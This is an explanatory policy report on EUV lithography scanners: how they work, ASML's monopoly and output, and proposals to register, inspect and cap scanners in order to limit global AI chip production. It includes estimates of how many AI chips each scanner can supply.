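# Registering and monitoring EUV lithography scanners to cap leading-edge chip capacity

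## How EUV scanners work and why only one company makes them

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The machines that do the printing are called EUV scanners. Outside China, every chipmaker at the leading edge, meaning the most advanced production processes in commercial use, depends on them, including the makers of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Only one company, ASML of Veldhoven in the Netherlands, builds EUV scanners. It delivers a few dozen a year, and a few hundred exist. Governments could in principle limit how many AI chips the world can make by agreeing to register every scanner, monitor its location and use, and limit new deliveries. Whether such an agreement could work depends in part on what the scanners do in a chip factory and why no other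 company sells them.

### Printing a chip layer by layer

A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. It builds the circuits in layers, starting with the transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and then adding many levels of metal wiring above them. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and loads it into a scanner. The scanner projects light onto the resist in the pattern of a mask, a plate that holds that layer's design. The light changes the resist it hits, so that a developing liquid dissolves some areas and leaves others. Other machines etch away the material in the gaps or add new material there, then strip off the remaining resist, and the fab starts the next layer. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) compares the process to developing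 a photograph and notes that fabs repeat it dozens of times per wafer. Finally, a saw cuts the wafer into separate chips.

A wafer pass is one exposure of one whole wafer for one layer. A scanner's throughput is the number of wafer passes it completes in an hour.

Only the finest layers of a chip need EUV. Even in its 3-nanometre process, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures processors for Nvidia and Apple, still does most patterning steps on immersion DUV scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. These older scanners use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, focused through a layer of water. The "3" in "3-nanometre" is the name of a technology generation and does not measure anything on the chip.

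Fabs use both kinds of scanner for logic chips, which compute, and for memory chips, which store data. AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's, are logic chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI. They work beside stacks of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and the newest DRAM also has layers patterned with EUV. ASML (2026) reported that memory accounted for 49 per cent of its system sales by value in the second quarter of 2026, and logic for 51 per cent.

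### Why a shorter wavelength prints finer features

A short formula gives the smallest feature that a scanner can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

"Feature" here means half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern of parallel lines. The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus onto the wafer, and a wider cone gives a sharper image. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the shape of the illumination, the corrections that engineers draw into the mask, and the quality of the resist. Chipmakers have worked for decades to lower k₁, but the laws of optics prevent it from going below 0.25 in a single exposure.

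Today's standard EUV scanner has a numerical aperture of 0.33. With k₁ at 0.32, the formula gives 0.32 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33, or about 13 nanometres, which matches the resolution Tom's Hardware lists. An immersion DUV scanner has a numerical aperture of 1.35, and at the same k₁ it reaches only 0.32 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 46 nanometres.

| Scanner | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature at k₁ = 0.32 (nm) | Floor at k₁ = 0.25 (nm) |
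|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 46 | 36 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 13 | 10 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 8 | 6 |

EUV light has a wavelength about fourteen times shorter than that of immersion DUV, but it prints features only about three and a half times finer because EUV optics focus a much narrower cone of light. The finest layers of a current chip are still too fine for even a perfect single DUV exposure, which cannot print features below 36 nanometres. Chipmakers can get below that limit by multipatterning, which means printing one fine layer in several coarser steps, but this adds processing and more chances of error.

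The third row of the table covers the High-NA EUV scanner, ASML's newest type, whose optics collect light over a wider angle. ASML therefore calls the standard type "low-NA". ASML (2026) reported in April that a single High-NA exposure can replace three or four low-NA ones in some layers. High-NA machines are still few. ASML booked sales of two in the first quarter of 2026 and one in the second. Intel already uses them for part of its processor production. Samsung plans to follow in 2028 and TSMC around 2030, according to Earnings Whispers' *ASML Holding N.V. Q3 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

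### Inside an EUV scanner

No lamp or ordinary laser gives off enough light at 13.5 nanometres, so the scanner makes its light from tin. A nozzle shoots droplets of molten tin into a vacuum vessel, 50,000 a second by VerWey's figures. Each droplet is about 30 micrometres wide, thinner than most human hairs. A powerful carbon dioxide laser hits each one twice in flight. The first, weaker pulse flattens the droplet into a thin disc, which gives the second pulse a larger target. A few millionths of a second later, the second pulse heats the disc into a plasma (a gas of charged particles), which radiates strongly at 13.5 nanometres.

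The plasma shines in all directions. A bowl-shaped collector mirror, with the plasma at its focus, gathers part of the light and sends it through a small opening into the rest of the machine. Hydrogen gas flows through the vessel to keep tin debris from fouling the mirror.

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the scanner directs the light with mirrors in a near-vacuum instead of using lenses. Ordinary metal mirrors would absorb it too, so each mirror is coated with dozens of alternating films of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick and spaced so that their faint reflections add up. Each mirror still reflects only about 70 per cent of the light that reaches it, so less than 3 per cent remains after ten reflections (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). Because so much light is lost, the source has to be very powerful, and a brighter source lets the scanner process more wafers per hour.

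One group of mirrors shapes the beam into a narrow curved strip and directs it at the mask. The mask is also a mirror, coated with light-absorbing material wherever the pattern should stay dark. It hangs from the mask stage, a moving platform that sweeps it through the strip of light. A second group of mirrors shrinks the reflected image to a quarter of its size and projects it onto the wafer, which sits on its own moving platform, the wafer stage. The two stages move in step, the mask four times as fast as the wafer, so that the strip of light scans across the whole pattern, which is why the machine is called a scanner. One sweep prints a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, which is also the largest chip the machine can print in one piece. The wafer stage then moves to the next field, and the process repeats until the wafer is full. Meanwhile, the machine measures the next wafer on a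 second wafer stage, and the two wafer stages swap places when the first wafer is finished.

ASML's current low-NA model can process 230 wafers an hour, which leaves just under 16 seconds per wafer for the whole sequence. In that time the machine has to align each pattern with the earlier layers to within about one nanometre.

### The suppliers and the monopoly

VerWey reports that ASML makes only about 15 per cent of an EUV scanner. Some 5,000 suppliers provide the rest, including 100,000 parts and two kilometres of hosing. The finished machine weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in 40 containers. Most of the parts come from firms that ASML could replace with some effort, but a few firms could not be replaced. Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, develops the light source. The German machine-tool maker Trumpf builds the laser that fires at the tin. Zeiss, also German, makes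 the mirrors, which are among the smoothest objects ever manufactured. The only other optics supplier VerWey lists is Berliner Glas, which ASML owns.

The monopoly grew out of more than thirty years of development that nearly everyone else abandoned or never joined. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented early images made with EUV light, and his audience doubted that they were real. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed the same approach to the US government that year. VerWey quotes the reviewers, who were sure that silicon circuits would never need features as small as 0.1 micron (100 nanometres), about eight times coarser than an EUV scanner prints today. American national laboratories took up the idea in 1988, and Intel committed $200 million to it in 1992. ASML shipped its first EUV scanners for production in 2013, and the first electronic devices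 with EUV-made chips went on sale only in 2019.

Few companies could fund the development of a product for so long without revenue from it. Nikon, a leading rival to ASML in older scanners, built experimental EUV machines and then withdrew. ASML had help from Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which in 2012 together bought 23 per cent of its shares and paid €1.38 billion towards its research.

Much of the science behind EUV lithography appeared in journals, patents and conference talks, and VerWey's history draws largely on that public record, so secrecy explains less of ASML's position than one might expect. A newcomer would mainly lack suppliers that can make the mirrors and the light source, and experience keeping such machines running in customers' fabs. It would also have to win over customers who already own ASML's machines and have built their processes around them.

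No other technique has displaced EUV light either. Tom's Hardware names one credible alternative, nanoimprint machines from the Japanese company Canon, which press a pattern into the resist like a stamp. They cost roughly $15 to $20 million, a fraction of the price of an EUV scanner. But they handle only 80 to 100 wafers an hour and align layers less precisely, and a particle caught between stamp and wafer can ruin a chip. No major contract manufacturer has committed to using them to make logic chips in volume.

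ASML has no competitor, so it can charge high prices. Tom's Hardware puts a current low-NA scanner at roughly $180 million and a High-NA scanner at about $380 million, while the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports prices of up to $300 million for EUV machines.

### How many ASML makes, and why not more

ASML sold 44 EUV scanners in 2024 and 48 in 2025. It raised its production plans for the following years twice during 2026. In April it expected to make at least 60 low-NA scanners that year and at least 80 in 2027 if customers wanted them. In July ASML (2026) raised that year's figure to around 65 and announced 30 per cent more capacity for 2027, or about 85 machines. It was also looking into adding a further 30 per cent for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110.

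| Year | EUV scanners | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 44 | sold |
| 2025 | 48 | sold |
| 2026 | about 65 (low-NA only) | expected |
| 2027 | about 85 (low-NA only) | planned |
| 2028 | about 110 (low-NA only) | under study in July 2026 |

The increase from 48 to 65 understates the growth in low-NA scanners, because the earlier figure seems to include High-NA machines. Dolphin Research, an investment-research service, counts 44 low-NA scanners in 2025, which would make the increase nearly 50%. In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, put it at more than 50%.

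In October, Fouquet said that ASML's planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that the company was looking for ways to add more, especially from 2028 on. Some customers were already asking to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

Specialised suppliers seem likelier to limit production than money. ASML earned a net profit of about €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Each additional scanner needs another full set of mirrors, and Zeiss cannot turn to a second manufacturer for them. It has to add its own polishing and measuring equipment and train people to use it, months or years before the extra scanners leave Veldhoven. When journalists asked in April whether ASML could keep up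 with demand, its finance chief, Roger Dassen, pointed to the company's close work with Zeiss, according to a news report posted on the industry forum SemiWiki. ASML also needs more room, and on 8 September 2026 it began building a second large campus in nearby Eindhoven.

Growth of 30 per cent a year is fast for a machine this complex, and the limit on production is somewhat flexible, since ASML added five scanners to its planned 2026 output between April and July. Capacity also depends on how fast each machine prints. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 says throughput rose from 160 wafers an hour on the previous low-NA model to 230 on the current one, so ten new scanners can process as many wafers as more than fourteen old ones.

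## What an agreement on EUV scanners would require, and the argument for it

An agreement to limit the supply of AI chips could target EUV scanners because they are far easier to track than the chips themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. There are only a few hundred EUV scanners, all huge and all made by one company. Other parts of the chip industry are also concentrated, but less so. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, uses an index of market concentration on which a market with a single seller scores the maximum of 10,000. EUV lithography scores 10,000, while high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI accelerator, comes from three firms and scores 4,174.

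### The duties of the parties

The parties would have to include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and every country with a fab that uses EUV scanners. They would agree to declare every scanner, report moves and decommissioning, admit inspectors, share operating data and service records, and keep new deliveries under a limit. Arms-control treaties and recent proposals for AI treaties offer models for most of these duties.

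The declarations would form a register that lists each scanner's identity, location, owner, model and state (running, idle, in storage or dismantled). Arms control treaties often begin with such an inventory. The countries that signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed their capital ships and promised to notify each other when they replaced one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a similar rule for AI chips. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans. Its draft treaty gives each government 120 days to register every cluster of chips above a small size, and requires an update at least every 90 days. Governments should find such deadlines easier to meet for a few hundred scanners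 than for millions of chips.

Under the same draft, anyone transferring AI chips must give 14 days' notice and get approval from a joint technical body, and inspectors may watch the transfer. Broken and retired chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell their parts without permission. A similar rule for scanners would keep parties from stripping retired machines for spare parts, including mirrors they could not buy elsewhere.

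Inspectors would visit fabs to check the machines on the floor against the register, both routinely and at short notice when a party suspects a violation. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories, where inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Watching the gates of a fab could work for EUV scanners too, because they are bulky.

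A scanner also sends operating data, or telemetry, to ASML, whose engineers record the repairs they make and the parts they fit. Sharing some of this information would help the other parties check where a scanner is and how much it runs. The START I treaty of 1991 set a precedent by requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the equipment needed to read it. But that data belonged to governments, while scanner telemetry would reveal the business of private chipmakers, who would want to restrict what other countries see.

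### Three kinds of cap

Negotiators could set the limit in three ways.

| Kind of cap | What it limits | Who must comply | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery cap | New scanners delivered per year | ASML | The installed base and the output of each scanner |
| Cap on the number of scanners | The installed base, meaning all scanners delivered and not yet decommissioned | ASML and the owners of scanners | The output of each scanner |
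| Output cap | Wafer passes that scanners perform per year, whatever their number | Chipmakers | The number of AI chips made with those passes |

A delivery cap slows growth but does not stop it. If the parties held ASML to 48 scanners a year, the number it sold in 2025, chipmakers would still receive 240 more over five years. But the effect would be large, since ASML plans to make far more than 48 in 2027. A delivery cap is also the easiest of the three to enforce, because one company makes every delivery.

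Under a cap on the number of scanners, ASML could deliver a new machine only after an owner had decommissioned an old one. Capacity could still rise, since replacing the previous low-NA model with the current one, for example, adds 44 per cent to throughput. The parties could account for this by weighting each scanner by its throughput. They would then also have to track field upgrades, the new hardware and software that speed up a scanner already in a fab.

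An output cap would close these gaps, because a party with faster scanners would still be limited to the same number of wafer passes. But the parties would have to measure how much every scanner runs, whereas the other two caps require only a reliable count. An output cap of zero would halt all production that depends on EUV.

Each of the three caps limits a total shared by AI chips, processors for phones and computers, and memory, so chipmakers could respond by giving AI chips a larger share.

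### What researchers have proposed

Several papers on verifying AI agreements discuss chipmaking machines, mostly as a way to check how many chips a country makes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a hypothetical treaty under which states report their cutting-edge AI chips and "the machines that make them" to an international organisation. The reports include locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers.

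Baker considers three ways a state might make chips secretly. It might under-report what its declared machines produce. To detect this, inspectors could fit instruments to the machines or their power systems, and monitor what the fab buys and what leaves it. A state might instead hide extra machines inside a declared fab, so inspectors would search for them and check the building's layout for secret rooms. Or it might build an entire fab in secret. Other states could then look for signs of construction, monitor equipment suppliers' sales and demand to inspect suspicious sites. Cameras and GPS devices would track machines in transit, and inspectors would watch the destruction of retired ones. Baker aims to show that methods from nuclear arms control could verify a count of AI chips. The hypothetical treaty sets no limit on the machines, and Baker does not recommend it as policy.

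Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* how inspectors could estimate a fab's capacity from its lithography machines. Inspectors who find EUV scanners know what kind of chips the fab can make, and the number of lithography machines puts an upper bound on how many. The authors do not calculate that bound. They cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent. Its inspectors tour a chemical plant, draw up an inspection plan, examine the site and review its records. The authors note that a state could evade fab inspections by concealing some of its manufacturing capacity.

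Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cover the whole supply chain. They propose a registry of key production facilities and a chain of custody, in which firms document each time components are transferred or stored. Intelligence agencies and an international body would track major inputs, including EUV scanners. Inspectors would monitor fabs with cameras and interview employees. Scher and Thiergart think tracking critical equipment such as EUV scanners would probably make it possible to prevent covert chip production for years, but they leave the details of that tracking to future work.

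They also judge fab inspections highly feasible within a year, but rate tracking materials and equipment as medium and expect it to take one to three years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates fab inspections only medium, meaning that they would take significant effort to put into practice. Scher worked on both papers, so the difference suggests that these ratings are rough.

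Some proposals from 2025 go beyond verification and would restrict production itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proposing a scanner register. Under its plan, an international body would keep a register of the equipment and components critical for making frontier chips. EUV and High-NA EUV scanners head the list, which also includes Zeiss optics and Cymer's light sources. Companies would declare what they hold and keep tamper-resistant records of transfers. A violator could lose access to further equipment. The paper also proposes production quotas, which governments would allocate to their manufacturers under an international agreement, but these would cover AI chips, not scanners.

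The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists EUV scanners among the key inputs to monitor and makes equipment for manufacturing AI chips harder to transfer than the chips themselves. Chip sales between parties have a presumption of approval, while each equipment sale needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because AI chips typically last only a few years, while the capacity to make them can last much longer. They worry that a country might join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. The council may also limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, with room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly.

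Barnett and colleagues describe the most drastic option, a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips. It would involve restricting equipment such as EUV scanners, watching for new fab construction and, where necessary, shutting fabs down. They argue that rival states could easily confirm a shutdown themselves, for example from satellite images and electricity use. A moratorium avoids the harder problem of verifying what existing chips compute, but they concede that its effect depends on how soon it starts, because it leaves those chips in place. The effect of any cap on scanners depends on timing for the same reason.

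In a 2026 survey, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only two, those of Al Ramiah and colleagues and Scher and colleagues, include export controls on fab equipment or caps on chip production. They expect secret fabs to remain too large and complex to build in the coming years. But secret fabs will become more practical if AI developers come to need fewer or simpler chips, so Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking equipment as well as chips.

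The other survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), assesses 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and calls supply-chain controls, including those on EUV scanners, the "most upstream enforcement point". Governments already restrict exports of the scanners, and Ansari considers monitoring fabs feasible today. A comprehensive system of production controls would take further engineering but no fundamental research. Ansari compares restrictions on advanced lithography to those on uranium enrichment technology, but calls the parallel imperfect. Ansari also warns that such controls work only while chip manufacturing remains concentrated.

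The literature describes limits on chips, methods for inspecting fabs, and a register that doesn't limit the number of scanners, but no one has combined these into an agreement that caps the number of EUV scanners and divides them among buyers.

### The argument in six premises

The argument for such an agreement is that capping scanners would limit the supply of new AI chips, and that the parties could verify the cap and would accept it. The argument depends on six premises.

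1. *AI chips need EUV passes.* A cap on scanners affects only the chips that fabs print with them. If chipmakers already made competitive AI chips without EUV, those chips would escape the cap from the first day. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which uses EUV.

2. *All EUV scanners are known.* The parties cannot enforce a limit if some scanners are missing from the register, and a country that suspected a rival of hiding some would have reason to hide its own. Baker found that nuclear inspectors repeatedly missed secret facilities when their system focused on declared ones. The register need not be perfect. How many missing scanners the agreement could tolerate depends on how many AI chips one scanner can make.

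3. *No scanner can be moved or run unnoticed.* A register that is accurate on the day the agreement begins soon loses its value if owners can quietly ship scanners to a hidden fab. Under an output cap, they could also cheat without moving anything, by running declared scanners for longer than they report.

4. *Limiting scanners limits output.* The yearly number of wafer passes equals the number of scanners, times their average throughput, times the hours that each one runs. A delivery cap restrains only the first of these. If chipmakers can raise the other two quickly, or get more computing power out of each wafer pass, then AI capacity will keep growing under the cap.

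5. *No other machine can replace EUV scanners.* Even if every AI chip needs EUV today, a cap would make EUV capacity scarce and so reward anyone who found a way around it. Chipmakers might do more with immersion DUV scanners, or China might build EUV scanners of its own. Scher and Thiergart warn that highly capable AI systems might themselves help to open up other ways of making chips.

6. *The costs and the division are acceptable to the parties.* Countries can refuse to join an agreement or withdraw from it, so a cap that works technically could still fail. It would cost ASML sales and could make phones and computers more expensive. The parties would also have to decide which countries and chipmakers receive the scanners that ASML may still deliver. China would be a particularly difficult case, because the Netherlands has kept ASML from selling it any EUV scanners since 2019, and a cap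 that preserved today's distribution would leave it with none.

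## How many AI chips one EUV scanner can make

The AI industry measures its capacity in gigawatts, the electrical power data centres draw when all their AI chips run at full load. Dylan Patel, who heads the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that about three and a half EUV scanners can expose the wafers for one gigawatt of AI chips in a year. At that rate, the roughly 314 scanners operating in mid-2026 could make about 90 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

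### Patel's calculation

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity built on Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI chips, takes about 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from the older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 lithography steps, of which 20 use EUV, so the 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million EUV passes. Patel puts the total for all three kinds of wafer at about 2 million EUV passes.

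He does not break down the remaining 900,000 passes. The 5-nanometre wafers need 10 to 15 passes each, or under 100,000 in total, which leaves just under five for each DRAM wafer.

Patel then assumes that a scanner completes 75 passes an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time:

passes per scanner per year = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 591,000

scanners per gigawatt a year = 2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4

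He rounds this up to 3.5, so one scanner supports about 0.3 gigawatts of new AI chips a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that one AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, and the group multiplies chip power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. At that rate, a gigawatt powers 400,000 chips, and one scanner makes nearly 120,000 a year. The number is lower for chips that draw more power, such as Rubin.

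A country that hid ten scanners, and had everything else a fab needs, could therefore make about 3 gigawatts of AI chips a year. The reward for cheating would be large. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion, while the three and a half scanners needed to make its chips in a year cost about $1.2 billion and last for many years.

### How fast scanners work in practice

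Patel's 75 passes an hour is about a third of the 230 at which ASML rates its current low-NA model. Much of the gap may come from the dose, the light energy that each square centimetre of resist receives. ASML rates its scanners' throughput at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. Chipmakers often need more because EUV light arrives as relatively few photons, scattered at random, so a low dose leaves some features underexposed. Tripling the dose would cut throughput from 230 to about 77 wafers an hour if exposure took up the whole cycle. The real fall would be smaller because the scanner spends part of each cycle moving the wafer.

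ASML's field data are a better test than its ratings. In *EUV Industrialization*, Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023) reported that customers' scanners had exposed 59 million wafers by the end of 2021 and 111 million a year later. ASML had shipped 127 scanners by the first date and 181 by the second, so the 52 million passes in 2022 come to about 338,000 per scanner, 57 per cent of Patel's figure. That average understates what a working scanner can do, because it includes older, slower models and machines that engineers were still assembling in customers' fabs. In the same year, 51 scanners each made more than 500,000 passes. The best scanner averaged over 2,900 passes a day for a week, which would be more than a million a year at the same pace.

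Fred Chen, a writer on lithography, used the same data in *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (2023) to calculate that the average scanner made 904 passes a day in late 2022, or fewer than 40 an hour. He considered high doses, idle time and maintenance as explanations for the low rate, though he cited reports that scanners were available more than 90 per cent of the time. If they ran at 120 wafers an hour or more when working, they must have stood idle for over 60 per cent of the time. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. This matters for a cap because chipmakers that use high doses cannot speed up without spoiling chips, whereas those with idle scanners could respond by running them more.

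A more recent estimate is also low. In March 2026 the South Korean memory maker SK hynix disclosed an order worth about $8 billion, enough for about 40 scanners. In *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, Chen (2026) assumed that half of them would help the company add 100,000 DRAM wafers a month, with each wafer needing five EUV passes. Each of those 20 scanners would then make 25,000 passes a month, or about 43 an hour at 80 per cent uptime. Chen reasons that SK hynix would have ordered fewer scanners if they worked much faster. But the split of the order is his guess, and a company that expects a shortage may buy scanners before it needs them.

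ASML's old planning rule comes closest to Patel's number. In 2018 the company estimated that one scanner could expose one layer on about 45,000 wafers a month, according to Live in the Future's *Semiconductor Math*. That is 540,000 passes a year, and scanners have become faster since.

Patel's figure is therefore plausible for a busy scanner, but probably too high as an average across all machines delivered. It may be too low as an upper bound, because the best scanners of 2022 already worked at nearly twice that pace.

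### Wafers, layers and yield

The 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres are harder to check. A Rubin accelerator contains two main processor dies (pieces of silicon), each close to the largest size a scanner can print, and about 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer. At 400,000 accelerators per gigawatt, those dies would fill about 13,000 wafers, or 27,000 if half of them failed. The other half of Patel's figure must come from other chips in the system. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* lists several that also use the 3-nanometre process, including Nvidia's Vera processor, the switches that connect the accelerators, and chips for optical links. It comes from Patel's own firm, SemiAnalysis, so it is not independent confirmation. Adding or removing 10,000 wafers would change his answer by about a third of a scanner.

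The higher the yield, the share of chips that work, the fewer wafers chipmakers need. If the yield at 3 nanometres rose by a quarter, for example from 60 to 75 per cent, they would need 44,000 wafers instead of 55,000. Yields usually improve as a process matures, so the number of scanners needed per gigawatt should gradually fall even if the scanners stay the same.

The layer counts are firmer. Live in the Future, citing the chip-technology site WikiChip, gives about 25 EUV layers for TSMC's first 3-nanometre process and about 19 for its cheaper successor. It forecasts 20 to 22 for the 2-nanometre process, so the next generation should not change the passes per wafer much. For DRAM, Chen reports that SK hynix uses four EUV layers in one recent generation and five in the next, which fits the just under five implied by Patel's total. Each additional EUV layer in DRAM adds 170,000 passes per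 gigawatt, because a gigawatt takes so many DRAM wafers.

The next table changes one input at a time. Its first row uses the unrounded figure of 3.4 scanners per gigawatt, which gives 93 gigawatts. Patel's rounded figure of 3.5 gives 90.

| Change to Patel's inputs | Scanners per gigawatt a year | Gigawatts a year from 314 scanners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 93 |
| 300,000 passes per scanner a year (Chen's reading of the SK hynix order) | 6.7 | 47 |
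| 338,000 passes (average for 2022) | 5.9 | 53 |
| 540,000 passes (ASML's 2018 rule) | 3.7 | 85 |
| 1.06 million passes (best week of 2022, kept up all year) | 1.9 | 166 |
| 1.8 million passes (rated 230 an hour, 90 per cent of the time) | 1.1 | 285 |
| Scanners run 80 per cent of the time | 3.8 | 83 |
| 25 EUV passes per 3-nanometre wafer | 3.8 | 82 |
| One more EUV pass per DRAM wafer | 3.7 | 86 |
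| Yield at 3 nanometres up by a quarter | 3.0 | 104 |
| Chips draw a quarter more power per wafer | 2.7 | 116 |

The estimate depends far more on how many passes a scanner makes in a year than on any other input. Plausible changes to the other inputs move it by a quarter at most, while the field data on passes are consistent with anything from about 50 to 170 gigawatts. The 80 per cent row reflects the long-run average share of capacity that fabs use, according to *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022). A scanner that is ready 90 per cent of the time may spend some of that time waiting for wafers.

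The last row shows a weakness of using gigawatts as the unit. Gigawatts measure electrical power, so if the next generation of chips draws more power from the same area of silicon, each scanner supports more gigawatts without making more chips. Gigawatts also don't account for gains in efficiency. Leading AI chips do about 40 per cent more computation per watt each year, according to Epoch AI, so a gigawatt of Rubin chips does much more computation than a gigawatt of chips from a few years ago.

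### The present scanners against present demand

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 30 gigawatts at full load. The scanners operating in mid-2026 could, in principle, make enough chips every year to draw three times that much power. For comparison, data centres of every kind used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts.

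The world adds much less than 90 gigawatts of AI chips a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the computing power of all AI chips tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was added that year. The new chips accounted for 20 of the 30 gigawatts if they were no more efficient than the old ones, or 15 if they were twice as efficient. For 2026, Patel expects about 20 gigawatts of new capacity in the United States alone. About 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone there since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the world may add around 28 gigawatts in 2026.

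The gap exists partly because the same scanners also print chips for phones and computers. But chipmakers could not reach 90 gigawatts just by dropping those customers. They would need about 5 million 3-nanometre wafers a year, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* implies that the world made about 1.4 million in 2025. Fabs would also have to install many other machines and convert production lines. Memory is the tighter limit for now. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, Epoch AI expects the high-bandwidth memory shortage to last through 2027.

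A freeze on the number of scanners would therefore have little effect at first. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because chips have become more efficient, their power draw has grown more slowly, at about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, sales would rise from 28 gigawatts in 2026 to about 50 in 2027 and 90 in 2028, when AI chips alone would need every scanner that existed in mid-2026. Other chips need scanners too, so the freeze would limit production sooner. Patel also expects ASML's output to become the main limit on AI computing in 2028 or 2029.

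After that, a freeze would have a large effect. Patel expects about 700 scanners by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. For simplicity, he leaves out any gains in throughput. ASML has raised its plans since he spoke. If it delivers 110 scanners a year from 2028 on, the total would reach about 760 by the end of 2030. A freeze at 314 would keep the ceiling near 90 gigawatts a year, less than half the capacity under either projection.

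### Why the stock keeps growing

All these figures are for new chips made each year, but AI developers can use every chip that still works. A cap on scanners limits only annual production, so the total stock of working chips keeps growing as long as new chips are added faster than old ones stop working.

Suppose a cap takes effect at the start of 2027, when the world has about 60 gigawatts of AI chips (30 sold by the end of 2025 plus nearly 30 from 2026). Suppose also that chips last five years and owners retire the original 60 gigawatts evenly, at 12 a year. The table shows how the world's total changes under three limits on how many gigawatts of new chips are added each year.

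| End of year | 30 GW of new chips a year | 15 GW a year | No new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2027 | 78 | 63 | 48 |
| 2028 | 96 | 66 | 36 |
| 2029 | 114 | 69 | 24 |
| 2030 | 132 | 72 | 12 |
| 2031 | 150 | 75 | 0 |

A cap that holds production at roughly its 2026 level lets the stock of AI chips grow to two and a half times its size in five years. A cap that halves production still lets the stock grow by a quarter. The stock levels off only when chips are retired as fast as they are made. At that point it equals yearly production multiplied by the lifetime of a chip, which is 150 gigawatts if production is 30 gigawatts a year, or 75 gigawatts if production is 15.

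To hold the stock of AI chips at 60 gigawatts, the parties would have to limit production to 12 gigawatts a year. Patel estimates that about 41 scanners could make that many chips, a small share of the 314 in operation. A cap on all scanners could hold AI chip production to that level only if it also cut deeply into the supply of other chips, or if the parties separately limited the share of wafers used for AI.

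The five-year lifetime is uncertain. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the last frontier model trained on it, but chips remain useful for other work after that. A cap would give owners a reason to keep them longer. Patel argues that an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, was worth more in 2026 than three years earlier, because chips were scarce and owners could earn more from each one by running better AI models. If owners retired no chips for five years, adding 30 gigawatts a year would raise the stock to 210 gigawatts by the end of 2031, rather than 150.

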